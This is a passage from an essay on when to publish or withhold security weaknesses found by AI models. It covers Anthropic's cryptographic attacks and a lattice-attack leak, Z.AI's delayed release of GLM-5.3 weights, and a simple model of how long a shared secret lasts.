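Publishing a result immediately makes sense when it threatens no system in use. Anthropic did this in July 2026 with two new attacks, described in its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use, and designers could learn from both before anyone came to depend on HAWK. But someone first has to be fairly sure that the result is harmless, and that can take time.

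A delay works best when it lasts until a specific event, such as an update reaching users. Otherwise no one can tell whether it was long enough. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. Two weeks may be enough to repair the flaws those partners find, but people who download the model can also use it against flaws that appear later. Epoch AI carried out its Firefox tests only weeks after the release. Delaying the release of weights is therefore more useful for discovering surprises in the model than for protecting software.

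A developer that gives selected people a head start has to choose between a small circle, which is safer, and a large one, which can repair more. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one in 1,000 chance per year of letting it reach the rival, and the rival might also discover it independently. The yearly rates add up, as in the earlier waiting-time model, and give these average lifetimes for the secret:

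| Rival's average time to find it alone | 20 people know | 1,000 people know |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 23 months | 8 months |
| 20 years | 14 years | 11 months |

Sharing a discovery with only a small group delays a rival by an extra 15 months if the rival is already close to making it, but by more than 13 extra years if it isn't. These numbers are invented, and real leaks also come from hacked computers, but they suggest that a government should put the strictest limits on access to discoveries that others are unlikely to make. If a rival is about to find a flaw anyway, telling 1,000 people who can repair it may be worth the extra risk.

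In November, Anthropic's models found a new attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. This attack was separate from the weaknesses in the December statement. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, recounts that the company first showed the work privately to several cryptographers, and that *Nature* was already speculating about a breakthrough on 26 November. Three days later, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who claimed to have been briefed, posted a scrambled version of the main paper's title. Someone had unscrambled it by the next morning, and Anthropic published the papers that evening.

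The attack turned out to need a quantum computer, and it beat existing methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. The mathematician Elliot Glazer said that keeping it secret for weeks had caused unnecessary panic. That is partly fair, since the rumours were much worse than the result. But the outside cryptographers had to see the work before they could tell the public it was harmless, and a few weeks is not long for checking new mathematics. Either fewer people should have known about the work, or the public should have been told earlier that it was under review.

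Those cryptographers also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, how hard they had tried and which systems had withstood the attacks. Companies could share much of this while withholding a working attack. The information would help people choose stronger encryption, but it would also help attackers avoid wasting time on the systems that are hardest to break.

Permanent secrecy suits a training method better than a weakness in somebody else's system. A company can profit from a secret training method on its own as long as competitors don't find it, although no outsider will correct the company's mistakes. Millions of other people have to act on a weakness in encryption, and they need a reason to. Anthropic and OpenAI have given them one without publishing the methods, and have set no date for publishing them. Once the old encryption systems are out of use, the methods would be of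 little help to a forger. But if the methods lead to a working attack, publishing them would still help anyone who had stored old messages to read them.
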